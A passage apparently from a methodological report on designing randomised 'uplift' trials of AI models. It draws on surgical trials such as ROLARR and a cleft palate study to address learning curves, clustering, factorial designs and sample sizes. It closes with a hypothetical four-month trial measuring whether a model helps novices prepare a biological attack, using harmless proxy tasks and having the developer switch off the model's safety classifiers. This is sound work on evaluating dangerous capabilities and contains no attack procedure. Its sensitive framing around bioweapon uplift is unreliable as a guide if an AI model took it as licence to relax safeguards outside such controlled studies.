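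These figures don't show that the trial's result was wrong. Nearly half the surgeons didn't reply, and some of those who switched may have had good medical reasons. But the difference in experience is large, and requiring a minimum number of past operations might not have removed it, because surgeons can keep improving for years. Devereaux and colleagues cite a study of 15,427 bowel operations in which patients died less often when their surgeon had at least five years of experience after training than when the surgeon was in the first four.

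Expertise-based randomisation also addresses bias from surgeons' enthusiasm. A surgeon who believes in an operation may do it more carefully or judge its results more generously. When each surgeon does only their preferred operation, the surgeons in both arms believe in the operation they are doing.

Devereaux and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has limits. It suits established operations, because a new one has no experts yet. If operation A gives better results, surgeons who perform B can't expect to match them until they have acquired the skill that A's surgeons had. Ideally, each hospital should have both kinds of surgeon, because otherwise differences between hospitals could be mistaken for differences between operations.

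### Forty-three trials and twelve interviews

*A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 trials of this design in the medical literature up to 2012. Most compared substantially different treatments, and psychotherapy was as common as surgery and other procedures.

Only 12 of the 43 reports explained what made practitioners qualified to deliver the treatment in each arm. Readers of the other 31 can't check whether both groups were experts or whether one group was better. In eight trials, researchers randomly assigned practitioners to a treatment. This makes the two groups comparable, but it loses much of the design's appeal because some practitioners will get a treatment they don't normally use and will need training. Another 25 reports didn't explain how practitioners ended up in each arm.

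Just two trials adjusted their analysis for clustering, the tendency of one practitioner's patients to have similar results. Ten patients of the same surgeon provide less information than ten patients of ten surgeons, because an unusually good surgeon affects all ten results at once. The design effect measures how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the number of patients per practitioner. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between practitioners. Dividing the total number of patients by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent patients who would provide the same information.

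The median trial in the review had 111 patients, and the median numbers of practitioners in the two arms were six and five, or about ten patients per practitioner. One of the two trials that allowed for clustering assumed that ρ was 0.02, at which 111 patients would provide as much information as about 94 independent patients. The other measured values between about 0.10 and 0.22. At 0.20, the equivalent number would be only about 40. Clustering is less of a problem in conventional trials, because each surgeon treats patients in both arms and the surgeon's general skill largely cancels out. Conroy and colleagues describe the expertise-based design as a half-way house between randomising individuals and randomising whole groups, with the same limitations as randomising groups.

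The review gives some support to the claimed benefits. Where trials reported the figures, the median trial recruited 101% of its target, and 92% of its patients received their assigned treatment. But only 17 trials reported a recruitment target, and Cook and colleagues didn't compare these trials with conventional ones.

*Surgeons' and methodologists' perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design* (Cook, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reports one researcher's interviews with eight surgeons and four methodologists in the UK. All the surgeons were willing in principle to join either an expertise-based or a conventional trial. Supporters of the expertise-based design liked testing each operation in its "best light", with surgeons who were comfortable doing it. Most interviewees still regarded the conventional design as the default. One methodologist preferred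 using the same surgeons in both arms if possible, because that removes one possible explanation for a difference in results.

Other objections were practical. Two surgeons may have very different waiting lists, and a patient who has come to trust one surgeon may have to see another. One interviewee said a surgeon had left an earlier trial after realising what handing over patients involved. Interviewees also struggled to define an expert. One said that surgeons inflate their case numbers and understate their complications, and that some get very good after ten operations while others take 40. One surgeon thought methodologists worried too much about biases that were trivial compared with those in ordinary treatment. The study had only 12 interviewees, several of whom the interviewer already knew, so it can't show how common these opinions are.

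### Why uplift trials can't copy the design

In a surgical trial, researchers randomise patients and measure their health, while surgeons deliver the treatment. A participant in an uplift trial fills both the patient's and the surgeon's roles, because they use the tool and researchers measure their success.

The task is the nearest equivalent of the patient in a surgical trial, but randomising tasks achieves much less than randomising patients. Patients differ in ways nobody can fully measure, and a patient can't usually have both operations, so surgical researchers need a random draw to make the two groups alike. An uplift team can give every participant the same tasks. Differences between the participants could still mislead the team, and randomising tasks doesn't balance those differences.

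The question is also different in surgery. A patient gets an operation and a surgeon together, so comparing one such combination with another can help the patient choose. Releasing an AI model gives the same people a new tool rather than replacing them with a different group.

An uplift team can adapt the design by randomising tasks between people who already use different tools, randomising people to long training in one tool, or randomising both AI access and training.

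### Practised AI users against practised searchers

The closest copy would recruit some people who are already good with AI and others who are already good at searching, then randomly assign tasks to the two groups. Nobody would have to learn a new tool or give up an old one. But the result would mix the effect of the tool with differences between the people who took up each one.

Suppose the AI users succeed at 30% of tasks and the searchers at 10%. If the AI users would have succeeded at 15% had they practised searching as much instead, then AI accounts for 15 of the 20 points, and the other five come from differences between the two groups of people. The comparison could also understate AI's effect, because the skilled searchers may include librarians and researchers who would do well with any tool.

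Adjusting for education and test scores would help, but it would miss traits such as persistence, which may be why someone mastered the tool. As more people use AI, skilled searchers who have avoided it will also become fewer and less typical.

Calling this a randomised trial would be misleading, because the comparison that matters is observational. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says researchers should be able to state their finding in the form "assignment to" a given kind of AI access "caused" an estimated change. They can't do that here because nobody was assigned to AI access.

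A hybrid design would be more informative. *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears* (MacDermid, Holtby and colleagues, 2006) describes one planned for a 250-patient trial of shoulder surgery. Surgeons with more than two years of experience in both operations, some of it recent, would join a conventional trial. Surgeons who were better at one operation or preferred it would do only that one. The team also planned to compare the two designs on enrolment, dropout and departures from the assigned operation.

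In an uplift trial, people who did well on entry tests of both AI and search would get one or the other at random, while specialists would keep to their own tool. Only the people with both skills would provide a fair estimate of what AI adds. If they scored 14 points higher with AI, and AI specialists outscored search specialists by 20, the extra six points might reflect differences between the people who choose each specialism, or specialists' greater skill with their tools. A team with few places for participants should give most of them to people with both skills. Specialists are mainly useful for showing how well committed AI users can perform.

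### Months of training in one tool

A team can randomly assign who becomes an AI user, so that people's own choices don't determine it. The team recruits people of similar skill, gives a random half a long course in working with AI alongside search, and gives the rest an equally long course in search alone. It then tests each group with the tools it trained on. This design resembles the eight trials that randomly assigned practitioners. It also builds on the earlier design in which each arm trains in its own tool, but lengthens the training from hours to months.

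The main obstacle is time. On the exponential learning curve, 100 hours of practice would take people 99% of the way to the plateau if the time constant is 20 hours, but only 28% if it is 300 hours. Giving 150 participants 100 hours each would require 15,000 hours in total. If the practice is spread over several months, the model may change during the trial, and the search group would have to avoid AI at home and at work as well as in the laboratory.

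Because the training comes after the random draw, the team should also try to test people who quit the training. If ambitious participants left the search course to learn AI and weren't tested, the uplift would look too large.

This design measures the combined effect of the tool and months of practice with it. That may be enough to estimate what a patient attacker could do. It doesn't show how much the AI would help a beginner, so it can't show how much of the uplift depends on practice.

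Companies often release products in stages, which could make long practice cheaper to study. A university researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw staged releases as a missed opportunity, because companies could work with academics to turn them into experiments at little extra cost. For example, a company could give an AI system to a randomly chosen half of a group of customers six months before the other half. Later, researchers would give everyone the same model and the same harmless tasks.

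Any difference beyond chance would come from the earlier access, but many customers might barely have used it. If 30% used it seriously and became 10 percentage points more likely to succeed, the average difference would be 3 points. With success rates near 50%, the researchers would need about 8,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is far too many for a laboratory study, but perhaps not for a large AI company using short online tasks.

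### Randomising AI access and training together

A factorial trial randomises two things at once. If these are AI access and training, the four groups receive AI access only, training only, both or neither. Suppose the training covers both AI and search, and the success rates are as follows.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Trained | 14% | 30% | 16 |
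| Gain from training, in points | 4 | 15 | 11 |

AI access adds 5 points for untrained people and 16 for trained people. The 11-point difference is the interaction, which measures how much training increases the benefit of AI. Because training was assigned at random, the increase is an effect of the training. Comparing the CATEs of existing beginners and experienced users can't establish that.

People with both training and AI succeed 20 points more often than people with neither. Of those 20 points, AI alone accounts for 5, training alone for 4 and their interaction for 11. A trial with only those two groups could measure the total difference but not how much of it came from each source.

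Anand recommends that companies give staff short training in working with language models, because participants who were good at this gained more. But Anand didn't randomise that skill, so the finding doesn't show that training would produce the same gains. A factorial trial would test that directly.

*Training for Technology* came close to a factorial design. It divided 164 law students taking an exam into three groups: no AI, optional access to a language model, and optional access after about ten minutes of training. Access alone didn't improve results. Training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%, and trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access. No group received the training without AI, so the trial can't show whether the training would have helped students who never used the model. In the invented trial, leaving out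 that group would hide that 4 of the 15 points trained AI users gained didn't depend on AI.

The team should randomise training first and AI access only after the course, so that dropouts from the course can't distort the 16-point uplift. Dropouts can still distort the 11-point interaction, because the trained group would contain only people willing to finish a course, while the untrained group would include people who would have quit.

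Giving the untrained group an equally long course on something irrelevant would reduce this problem, though it would be expensive. The team could offer them the real training after the trial as an incentive to stay. It should schedule trained and untrained people at different times so that they don't exchange tips.

#### How many people a factorial trial needs

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size. The main effect of AI is the average of the two uplifts, here 10.5 points, and the interaction is the difference between them. The random error in the difference is as large as the error in the sum, and the average is half the sum. The interaction's error is therefore twice the main effect's, and halving it takes four times as many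 participants.

With the success rates in the table, a trial would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, and about 1,420 for the interaction. The second number is slightly less than four times the first because the interaction is slightly larger than the main effect. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect would take 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect, or more than 6,000. These figures use the conventional 5% significance level, but the guidelines recommend 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the number needed for the interaction from 1,420 to about 2,400.

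A factorial trial with 150 people would have little chance of detecting the interaction. An estimated interaction of 11 points would have a margin of error of about 24 points, so the result would be compatible with training either greatly increasing uplift or reducing it.

Researchers can also misread a larger trial by testing each row of the table separately. With 400 people, the margins of error would be about 9 points on the untrained uplift of 5 and 11 points on the trained uplift of 16. Only the trained uplift would be statistically significant, but that wouldn't show that AI helps only trained people, or even that the two uplifts differ. The difference between them is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The guidelines therefore call for a test of the interaction itself.

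The team should also decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or as a ratio. If training raised success from 10% to 20% without AI and from 15% to 30% with it, the uplift from AI would double from 5 points to 10, but the risk ratio would be 1.5 for both trained and untrained participants. One analyst could report that training doubled the uplift and another that it made no difference. Percentage points are again the better choice for questions about threats.

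If a team only wants to know what practised people can do, it can train everyone and then randomise AI access, without running a factorial trial. In the example, about 200 people would be enough to detect the 16-point uplift. The factorial design is worth its much higher cost when the team wants to know how much training changes the uplift, for example because a developer needs to know whether a reassuring result among beginners will last.

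### Several tasks from each person

Uplift teams often struggle to recruit enough people, so they may ask each participant to do several tasks. This creates another kind of clustering, because results from the same person tend to be similar. In the design effect formula, m is then the number of tasks per person, and ρ is the share of variation that comes from differences between people.

If 40 people do five tasks each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 results carry about as much information as 91 independent ones.

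| People | Tasks each | Results | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 119 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The first few extra tasks help a lot, but even an unlimited number would not raise the effective sample size of 40 people above about 133. The team would learn almost exactly how good those 40 people are but remain unsure about everyone else. The team also has to guess ρ before the trial, preferably from a pilot. With five tasks each, the effective sample size would be about 143 if ρ were 0.1 and 67 if it were 0.5.

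Ignoring clustering makes results look more certain than they are. With success rates near 50%, an analyst who treated the 200 results as independent would calculate a margin of error of 14 percentage points on the uplift, when the correct figure is about 21. If the AI had no effect, this analyst would find a statistically significant effect about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

These calculations assume that each person works either with AI or without it throughout. If everyone instead does half of their tasks with AI and half without, as in METR's trial of software developers, steady differences between people cancel out. With ρ at 0.3, each result is then worth about 1.4 independent ones, provided that AI helps everyone equally. If it helps some people more than others, as it will if practice matters, clustering again makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

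A factorial trial can take advantage of this by switching AI access on and off across each person's tasks. The team still has to randomise training between people, because training can't be undone partway through. With ten short tasks each, about 100 people could be enough to detect the 11-point interaction, instead of 1,420 people doing one task each. If uplift also varied between people within the trained and untrained groups, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the team would need about 160 people.

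The risk is that someone who sees the AI solve one task may use the same approach on the next without it, which raises success without AI and makes the uplift look smaller. Trained people may learn more from watching the AI, so the measured interaction between training and AI access could shrink too. The team can limit this carryover by using tasks that have little in common and randomising their order. It can't do much to limit carryover when each participant spends weeks on one long piece of laboratory work, so the factorial design needs the larger number of people in that kind of trial.

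## Separating learning from the effect of AI in the analysis

When each participant does several tasks, a team can estimate how uplift changes with practice as well as its average size. Corrigan and colleagues trace the usual approach in surgery to work by Ramsay, Cook and others in 2001 and 2004. Researchers record each surgeon's experience at the time of each operation and include it in the statistical model alongside the treatment. Only four of the 28 official guidance documents that Conroy and colleagues reviewed covered the analysis of learning. The advice was to use time-series models for long series of results and multilevel models for short ones. Uplift trials usually have many people with a few results each, which suits a multilevel model. Such a model also allows for clustering in each person's results.

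### A model that includes practice

Suppose participants get a score out of 100 on each task, and the team measures practice in tens of hours spent on the trial's tasks. A simple model is

score = b0 + b1 × AI + b2 × practice + b3 × (AI × practice) + u + e

"AI" is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for people in the control arm.

| Term | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | 20 | Average control score before any practice |
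| b1 | −2 | Uplift before any practice |
| b2 | 3 | Points the control arm gains per ten hours |
| b3 | 4 | Extra points the AI arm gains per ten hours |
| u | Differs by person | How far someone is above or below the average for their arm |
| e | Differs by result | Everything else, including luck |

The uplift is b1 + b3 × practice. In this example it is −2 points at the start, zero after five hours and 14 after 40 hours. The coefficient b1 is the effect of AI for people with no practice, though readers can easily mistake it for the overall effect. If the analyst first subtracts the average amount of practice from each person's figure, b1 becomes the uplift at average practice. This changes the value of b1 but not the fitted lines.

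The term u accounts for clustering, but in this model everyone in an arm still improves at the same rate. If people's actual rates differ, the margin of error on b3 will be too small, because a few fast learners could produce the whole difference between the arms. The team can give each person their own rate of improvement, though this takes more data. It can also replace the straight lines with the exponential curve or with the logarithm of practice, under which each doubling of practice adds the same amount. For pass-or-fail tasks, the same terms usually predict the logarithm of the odds of success, and the team should convert the results into percentage points.

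### ROLARR and its reanalysis

ROLARR, the trial that required each surgeon to have done at least 30 operations, compared robotic with conventional keyhole surgery for rectal cancer. *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion* (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017) reports the main results for 471 patients and 40 surgeons in ten countries. The main outcome was how often surgeons had to convert to open surgery.

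Each surgeon did both kinds of operation, and the assignment procedure balanced the arms within each surgeon's patients. Marshall and colleagues explain that this was also meant to balance the arms at each stage of a surgeon's learning curve. About every three months, surgeons reported how many operations of each kind they had done, including those outside the trial, so the researchers could estimate a surgeon's experience on the day of each operation.

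Surgeons converted 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of conventional ones. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.61 (95% interval 0.31 to 1.21), so the robot might have cut the odds of conversion by two-thirds or raised them by a fifth. The team had expected to convert 25% of conventional operations, based partly on the CLASICC trial, but there were only 47 conversions across both arms. This result is too imprecise to support Jayne and colleagues' conclusion that robotic surgery by surgeons of varying experience "does not confer an advantage".

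The team had also planned an analysis of learning. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, added each surgeon's experience of both operations to the model and let the effect of the robot vary with that experience. Experience of conventional keyhole surgery made no clear difference in either arm. Robotic experience made no clear difference to conventional operations, but the robot did better relative to conventional surgery when the surgeon had more robotic experience. Each doubling of that experience multiplied the odds ratio by about 0.47 (interval 0.23 to 0.97).

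| Surgeon's previous robotic operations | Odds ratio for conversion, robotic compared with conventional | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 (median) | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 68 (mean) | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

The headline result of the reanalysis was a statistically significant odds ratio of 0.40, compared with a non-significant 0.61 in the original analysis. Much of that change comes from estimating the effect for a surgeon with the mean experience of 68 operations. A few very experienced surgeons pull that mean up, and the typical patient's surgeon had done about 50. At 50 operations, the odds ratio is 0.56, which is close to the original result and also not significant. The reanalysis mainly adds evidence that the original average combined surgeons who gained little from the robot with others who gained a lot.

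Because the trial balanced the arms within each surgeon's patients, experience is better described as an effect modifier, although Corrigan and colleagues describe the original analysis as confounded by learning. The 0.61 is a fair estimate for the mix of surgeons who took part, but not for experts.

The evidence for the learning effect is also fragile. Its P value was 0.042, and the researchers had tried eight mathematical shapes for each kind of experience and kept the best-fitting pair, which tends to make P values too small. They had to assume that all surgeons shared one learning curve, because a model with individual curves didn't give stable estimates. Two surgeons with a lot of robotic experience and little conventional experience had 49 patients and only one conversion between them. Leaving out the converted patient changed the effect of doubling robotic experience from 0.47 to 0.38.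 That is too large a change for one patient out of 464, although it made the learning effect stronger, and leaving out the most experienced surgeons gave similar estimates to the full analysis.

The model also combined two comparisons. It compared surgeons with themselves earlier in the trial, which can reveal learning, and with less experienced colleagues, who may differ in other ways. An uplift team can separate the two by using one term for each person's experience before the trial and another for their practice during it.

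Later trials support the idea that experts benefit from the robot. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) describes REAL, a Chinese trial of 1,171 patients that admitted only surgeons who had completed their learning curve and found fewer conversions with the robot. But a combined analysis of 15 trials put the risk ratio for conversion at 0.53 (interval 0.38 to 0.74), and ROLARR's unadjusted 0.66 is within that range. ROLARR may therefore have missed a real benefit because it had too few conversions, regardless of its surgeons' experience.

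### The cleft palate trial

*Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* analyses a trial in which 26 surgeons repaired the palates of 521 infants at either 6 or 12 months of age. The surgeons all used the same technique, and its developer had trained and certified them, but two had never used it before the training. The researchers first compared the age groups without accounting for learning. They then added to the analysis how many operations each surgeon had done in the trial and whether the surgeon had used the technique before.

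Operations on the younger infants took 7.1 minutes longer before the adjustment and 4.4 minutes longer after it. The trial's timetable probably caused this shift, which random assignment would normally prevent. Infants joined before they were six months old, so those assigned to early surgery had their operations first, when some surgeons were still slow. An uplift trial would have the same problem if people in one arm did their tasks earlier than people in the other.

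The adjusted model estimated that operation time fell by 0.57 minutes with each operation. When the researchers allowed for different rates of learning, the two newcomers' times fell by 0.73 minutes per operation, while the others' hardly changed. The newcomers did 154 of the 521 operations, enough to make surgeons in general appear to be improving. An uplift team that fits a single slope could also report steady learning when only a few beginners are getting better.

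Adjusting for learning barely changed the results for fistulas, which are holes left in the repaired palate. The odds ratio for early surgery went from 1.19 to 1.13, and neither was significant. The odds of a fistula fell by an estimated 0.9% with each operation a surgeon did, but the interval ran from a 2.6% fall to a 0.8% rise. Over 50 operations, that range becomes a 73% fall to a 49% rise. The trial is good evidence that the newcomers got faster, but only weak evidence that their patients' results didn't improve.

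### Comparing improvement in the two arms

In the invented example, the AI arm improves from 18 to 46 points over 40 hours and the control arm from 20 to 32. The control arm has no AI to learn, so its 12-point gain mostly reflects learning the task. Subtracting it from the AI arm's 28-point gain leaves 16 points, or four per ten hours, which is b3 in the model. The 16 points are a better estimate than the full 28 of how much people gained from learning the tool.

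The subtraction works only if both arms learn the task equally fast. If the AI adds five points of task learning, only 11 of the 16 points come from learning the tool. If people let the AI do their thinking and learn less about the task, more than 16 points do. To check this assumption, the team could give both arms a few tasks without AI at the start and end of the trial. A larger improvement in the AI arm would suggest that the AI had taught people the task.

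The calculation also assumes that the control arm isn't getting better at using its own tool. Suppose four of the control arm's 12 points come from better searching, and the AI arm doesn't improve at searching. Task learning is then worth eight points, and learning to use the AI is worth 20.

The choice of scale can even reverse the result. If success rises from 10% to 20% in the control arm and from 30% to 45% in the AI arm, the AI arm improves more in percentage points (15 against 10). But its odds of success multiply by 1.9, compared with 2.25 in the control arm. In a model based on odds, the control arm would therefore appear to learn faster.

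These assumptions affect only how the team explains the change in uplift. If the arms are comparable and everyone stays in the trial, the 14-point uplift after 40 hours is an effect of AI access, even if nobody can tell how much of it came from learning the tool.

### Model updates during the trial

Suppose people in the AI arm learn nothing during the trial. They average 30 points until halfway through, when a better model arrives, and 40 points afterwards. A straight line fitted to those scores rises by 15 points over the trial. An analyst who attributed that rise to learning would mistake the cause and overstate the change, which was 10 points. The control arm can't reveal the mistake because people in it don't use the model.

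Hong and colleagues' participants had GPT-5 for the last 12 of their 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone started together, so nobody was new to the trial when either model arrived. The team could add a term for the new model, but would then have to attribute any sudden jump to the update. If participants start at different times, the team can compare people with equal practice who are using different versions. If the developer still offers the old version, it would be better to give the update to a random half of the AI arm and keep the other half on the old version.

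The analysis should use the model version that was available to each person, not the one they chose. People who try a new model straight away are probably keener than average, so comparing them with everyone else could be misleading. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. The paper reports no significant effect on the results. Because so few people used the new model, even a 20-point gain in their scores would have raised the average by only about two points.

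### Harder tasks, dropouts and switching

A change in the difficulty of tasks can hide learning or look like learning. In Papachristofi and colleagues' study of three surgeons, one surgeon's results seemed to get worse after about 200 operations. The surgeons explained that this colleague had begun taking the riskiest patients and leaving easier ones to a newcomer. The easier patients may also explain why the newcomer seemed to learn quickly.

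An uplift team can avoid this by giving each participant the tasks in a different random order and including a term for each task in the model. When everyone does the tasks in the same order, differences in difficulty cancel out only if they affect both arms equally. If the AI can do the final task alone, for example, uplift would rise on that task, and the rise would look like tool learning. Hong and colleagues released tasks at different times and let participants choose which to attempt, though participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce a virus. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on individual tasks from difficulty, timing and who attempted each task, so a slope fitted across their five tasks would not measure learning.

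If weak users drop out of the AI arm, the average of the remaining users rises even if nobody improves. Suppose 10 of 40 people leave the AI arm, and the other 30 average 46 points after 40 hours. If the 10 would have averaged 20 points, the average for all 40 would have been 39.5. If nobody drops out of the control arm and it averages 32 points, the measured uplift is 14 points instead of 7.5.

Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. Counting them this way is reasonable for a final outcome, but in an analysis of learning, a zero for every missed task would look like a sudden loss of skill. A multilevel model can instead use the results people produced before leaving. This works if those results explain why they left, but not if they left because they could tell they had stopped improving. The team should show how the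 uplift changes under different assumptions about the missing results, including the assumption that dropouts would have made no further progress.

When people switch between working with and without AI, the analyst can adjust for carryover by adding a term for whether the previous task was done with AI, but only if the order varies. Ten participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* strictly alternated, so every task with AI followed one without it, and vice versa. No analysis of their results could separate the effect of having AI on the current task from the after-effect of the previous one, but a random order would make that possible.

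### Behaviour that the AI itself changes

Adjusting for how many messages people sent or how far they got through a task can remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure, because AI access affects both. It can also make the arms less comparable. Suppose only the most able 40% of the control arm find the right materials, while 60% of the AI arm find them with the AI's help. If the analyst compares only people who found the materials, the control group will be more able on average, and the AI will look less useful than it is.

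"Practice" in the model should mean the hours or number of tasks that the team scheduled for everyone, not how much people chose to use the AI, because heavier use can be a result of struggling. The amount they chose to use it is still worth reporting.

### Projecting to a plateau nobody reached

Extending the fitted curve beyond the end of the trial may not reliably show what practised users can do. The following two exponential curves are almost identical over the first 40 hours.

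| Hours of practice | Success if the plateau is 30% and τ is 60 hours | Success if the plateau is 60% and τ is 185 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| 40 | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 43.0% |

With 75 people in the AI arm, the margin of error on the success rate at 20 hours would be about 8 percentage points, so the trial could not detect the 0.6-point difference between the curves. Yet if the control arm stayed at 10%, the two curves would imply eventual uplifts of 20 and 50 points.

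Even hundreds of results may not be enough to show where a learning curve levels off. Papachristofi and colleagues fitted an exponential curve and a power curve to the results of a surgeon with more than 200 operations. The exponential curve gave a long-run death rate of 6.7%, while the power curve gave less than one in 100 million. For another surgeon, the estimate of when learning ended depended on the starting value given to the fitting software. Starting values of 200 to 220 operations gave an estimate near that range, while lower ones gave about 125.

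A confidence interval from one curve assumes that the curve has the right shape, so it leaves out uncertainty about the shape. The team should fit several plausible curves, each from several starting values, and report the results of all that fit about equally well. It can also fix the plateau at a series of values, such as 30%, 40% and 50%, and refit the rest of the curve each time. If the fit hardly gets worse as the plateau rises, the team should report that the data don't provide a useful upper limit for the plateau.

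The main result should be the uplift at levels of practice that participants reached, with an interval at each level, like the ROLARR estimates for 30, 50 and 100 operations. Any graph should mark where the data end. Corrigan and colleagues did this in one of their checks by using different colours for estimates beyond the data. If uplift is still rising when the trial ends, the team can report the last estimate with its interval and say that more practised users would probably gain more.

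## A worked design for a threat-relevant trial

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would help a motivated novice who has three months to prepare a biological attack. The hypothetical trial below studies a harmless version of that question with 240 people. It takes about four months, which is longer than developers usually have between finishing a model and releasing it, so it is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to publish a model's weights or loosen its safeguards.

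### What the trial estimates

The estimand is the difference, in percentage points, in the share of novices who would complete four harmless laboratory tasks if they prepared with the model and the internet rather than with the internet alone. The trial defines a novice as an adult with some university science and almost no laboratory experience, because developers' thresholds describe people with basic technical backgrounds.

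Preparation lasts 120 hours, or ten a week, because few volunteers could give more. Someone working full time could put in about 480 hours over the same period. With a time constant of 300 hours, 120 hours would take people 33% of the way to the plateau and 480 hours would take them 80%. The estimate therefore describes a part-time attacker and may be too low for a full-time one.

### Entry and random assignment

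Applicants take a subject quiz and tests of their skill at using AI and at searching. The team turns away people who already know the subject, because the research question is about novices. It accepts people who score low on the AI test, because the trial will train them.

Applicants then attend four paid sessions over two weeks before the team randomly assigns them to arms. Someone with a three-month plan probably wouldn't quit in the first two weeks, and people who leave before assignment can't unbalance the arms. Everyone must agree to study the subject only during sessions, as Hong and colleagues required, because the team can't see which tools people use at home.

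A statistician with no other role in the trial assigns half the participants to each arm, so nobody who trains or scores them can influence the draw. The statistician sorts participants into four groups by AI and search scores, then randomises in small blocks within each group to keep the arms almost equally skilled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends blocks for trials with fewer than 500 people. Hong and colleagues' statistician took random numbers from a public source at a time registered in advance, so outsiders could check that nobody had repeated the draw to get a convenient result.

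### Three months of preparation

In the first week, before any training, both arms do six short planning and troubleshooting tasks on a computer. They do six different ones after the three months. Comparing the arms each time measures uplift among beginners and then among the same people once they have prepared, without the cost of a factorial trial.

Each arm then takes a 20-hour course in its own tools, because an attacker without AI would also use the time to prepare. The AI arm learns to use the model and to recognise when to search instead. The control arm learns to search, read technical material and judge sources. Participants spend the other 100 hours studying the general subject and practising on harmless exercises. The AI arm can use the model to study, because a model could help an attacker by teaching them.

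An LC-CUSUM test on the practice exercises shows when each person has become competent with their tools. People who haven't yet passed spend more of their 100 hours with a coach, while those who have passed work alone. Nobody has to leave for failing, because removing people after randomization could make the arms differ. A wrong test result therefore wastes some coaching but doesn't bias the trial's result.

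The developer supplies one fixed version of the model, so any improvement during the trial comes from the users rather than a model update. The developer also switches off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, because the threshold concerns what the model could do for someone who got around them. Participants in both arms use the same kind of laptop with the same home page, so the AI arm doesn't also benefit from better software.

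### Final tasks, scoring and analysis

Participants have 40 hours over two weeks to attempt the four laboratory tasks. Each task has three steps that staff can check. The main outcome is whether a participant completes all four tasks, because an attacker who finishes most of a project may still have nothing that works.

The scorers don't know who had AI, since that knowledge could affect borderline decisions. Hong and colleagues hid group assignments from their staff by giving participants code numbers, having two coordinators who did no scoring collect the samples, and mixing samples from both arms. For written work, two people score each answer independently, and the team measures how often they agree.

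The team registers its analysis plan before anyone sees results by arm, so that it can't choose the most striking comparison afterwards. In the main analysis, the team reports the difference in completion rates with a 95% interval. It includes everyone assigned to an arm and counts people who drop out as not completing, because dropping out may depend on whether they had AI.

The team also plans to analyze how many of the 12 steps participants complete, and to directly compare uplift on the short tasks before and after preparation. Finally, the team runs the model alone on the short tasks, with the same instructions participants get, to see how much of the model's ability participants fail to use.

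### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 10% of the control arm and 25% of the AI arm would complete all four tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here, p1 and p2 are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The squared term is about 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or 97 people per arm.

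Hong and colleagues lost 16% of their participants over eight weeks. If 15% of people drop out of this trial and count as failures, the expected rates fall to 8.5% and 21.3%, and the number needed rises to 119 per group, so the trial recruits 240 people. Each would work for about 190 hours, so at $25 an hour their pay alone would exceed $1.1 million.

The guidelines' stricter 0.5% significance level would raise the basic sample size from 97 to 165 per arm. The guidelines recommend this level because false positives can set bad precedents in a young field. But when a trial informs a safety decision, missing a real uplift is usually the worse error, so the conventional 5% level seems better here.

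Even a successful trial of this size gives only a rough estimate. With 97 people per arm and success rates of 10% and 25%, the interval around the 15-point uplift would run from about 5 to 25 points.

### When almost nobody finishes

The calculation depends on a guess about how many people will succeed. Hong and colleagues combined guesses about three separate tasks, which compounds any errors in them. If people have an independent 50% chance at each of three tasks, 12.5% will complete them all, but if the chance is really 35%, only about 4% will.

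| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 97 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 219 |
| 2% | 5% | 586 |

In three of these rows, AI makes success 2.5 times as likely, but the lowest success rates require six times as many people as the highest. With 97 people per arm and true rates of 2% and 5%, the team should expect about two successes without AI and five with it. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, would have about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the difference.

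A pilot can prevent some of this. If none of 30 pilot participants succeed without AI, the true success rate is probably below 10%, so the team should make the tasks easier or allow more time.

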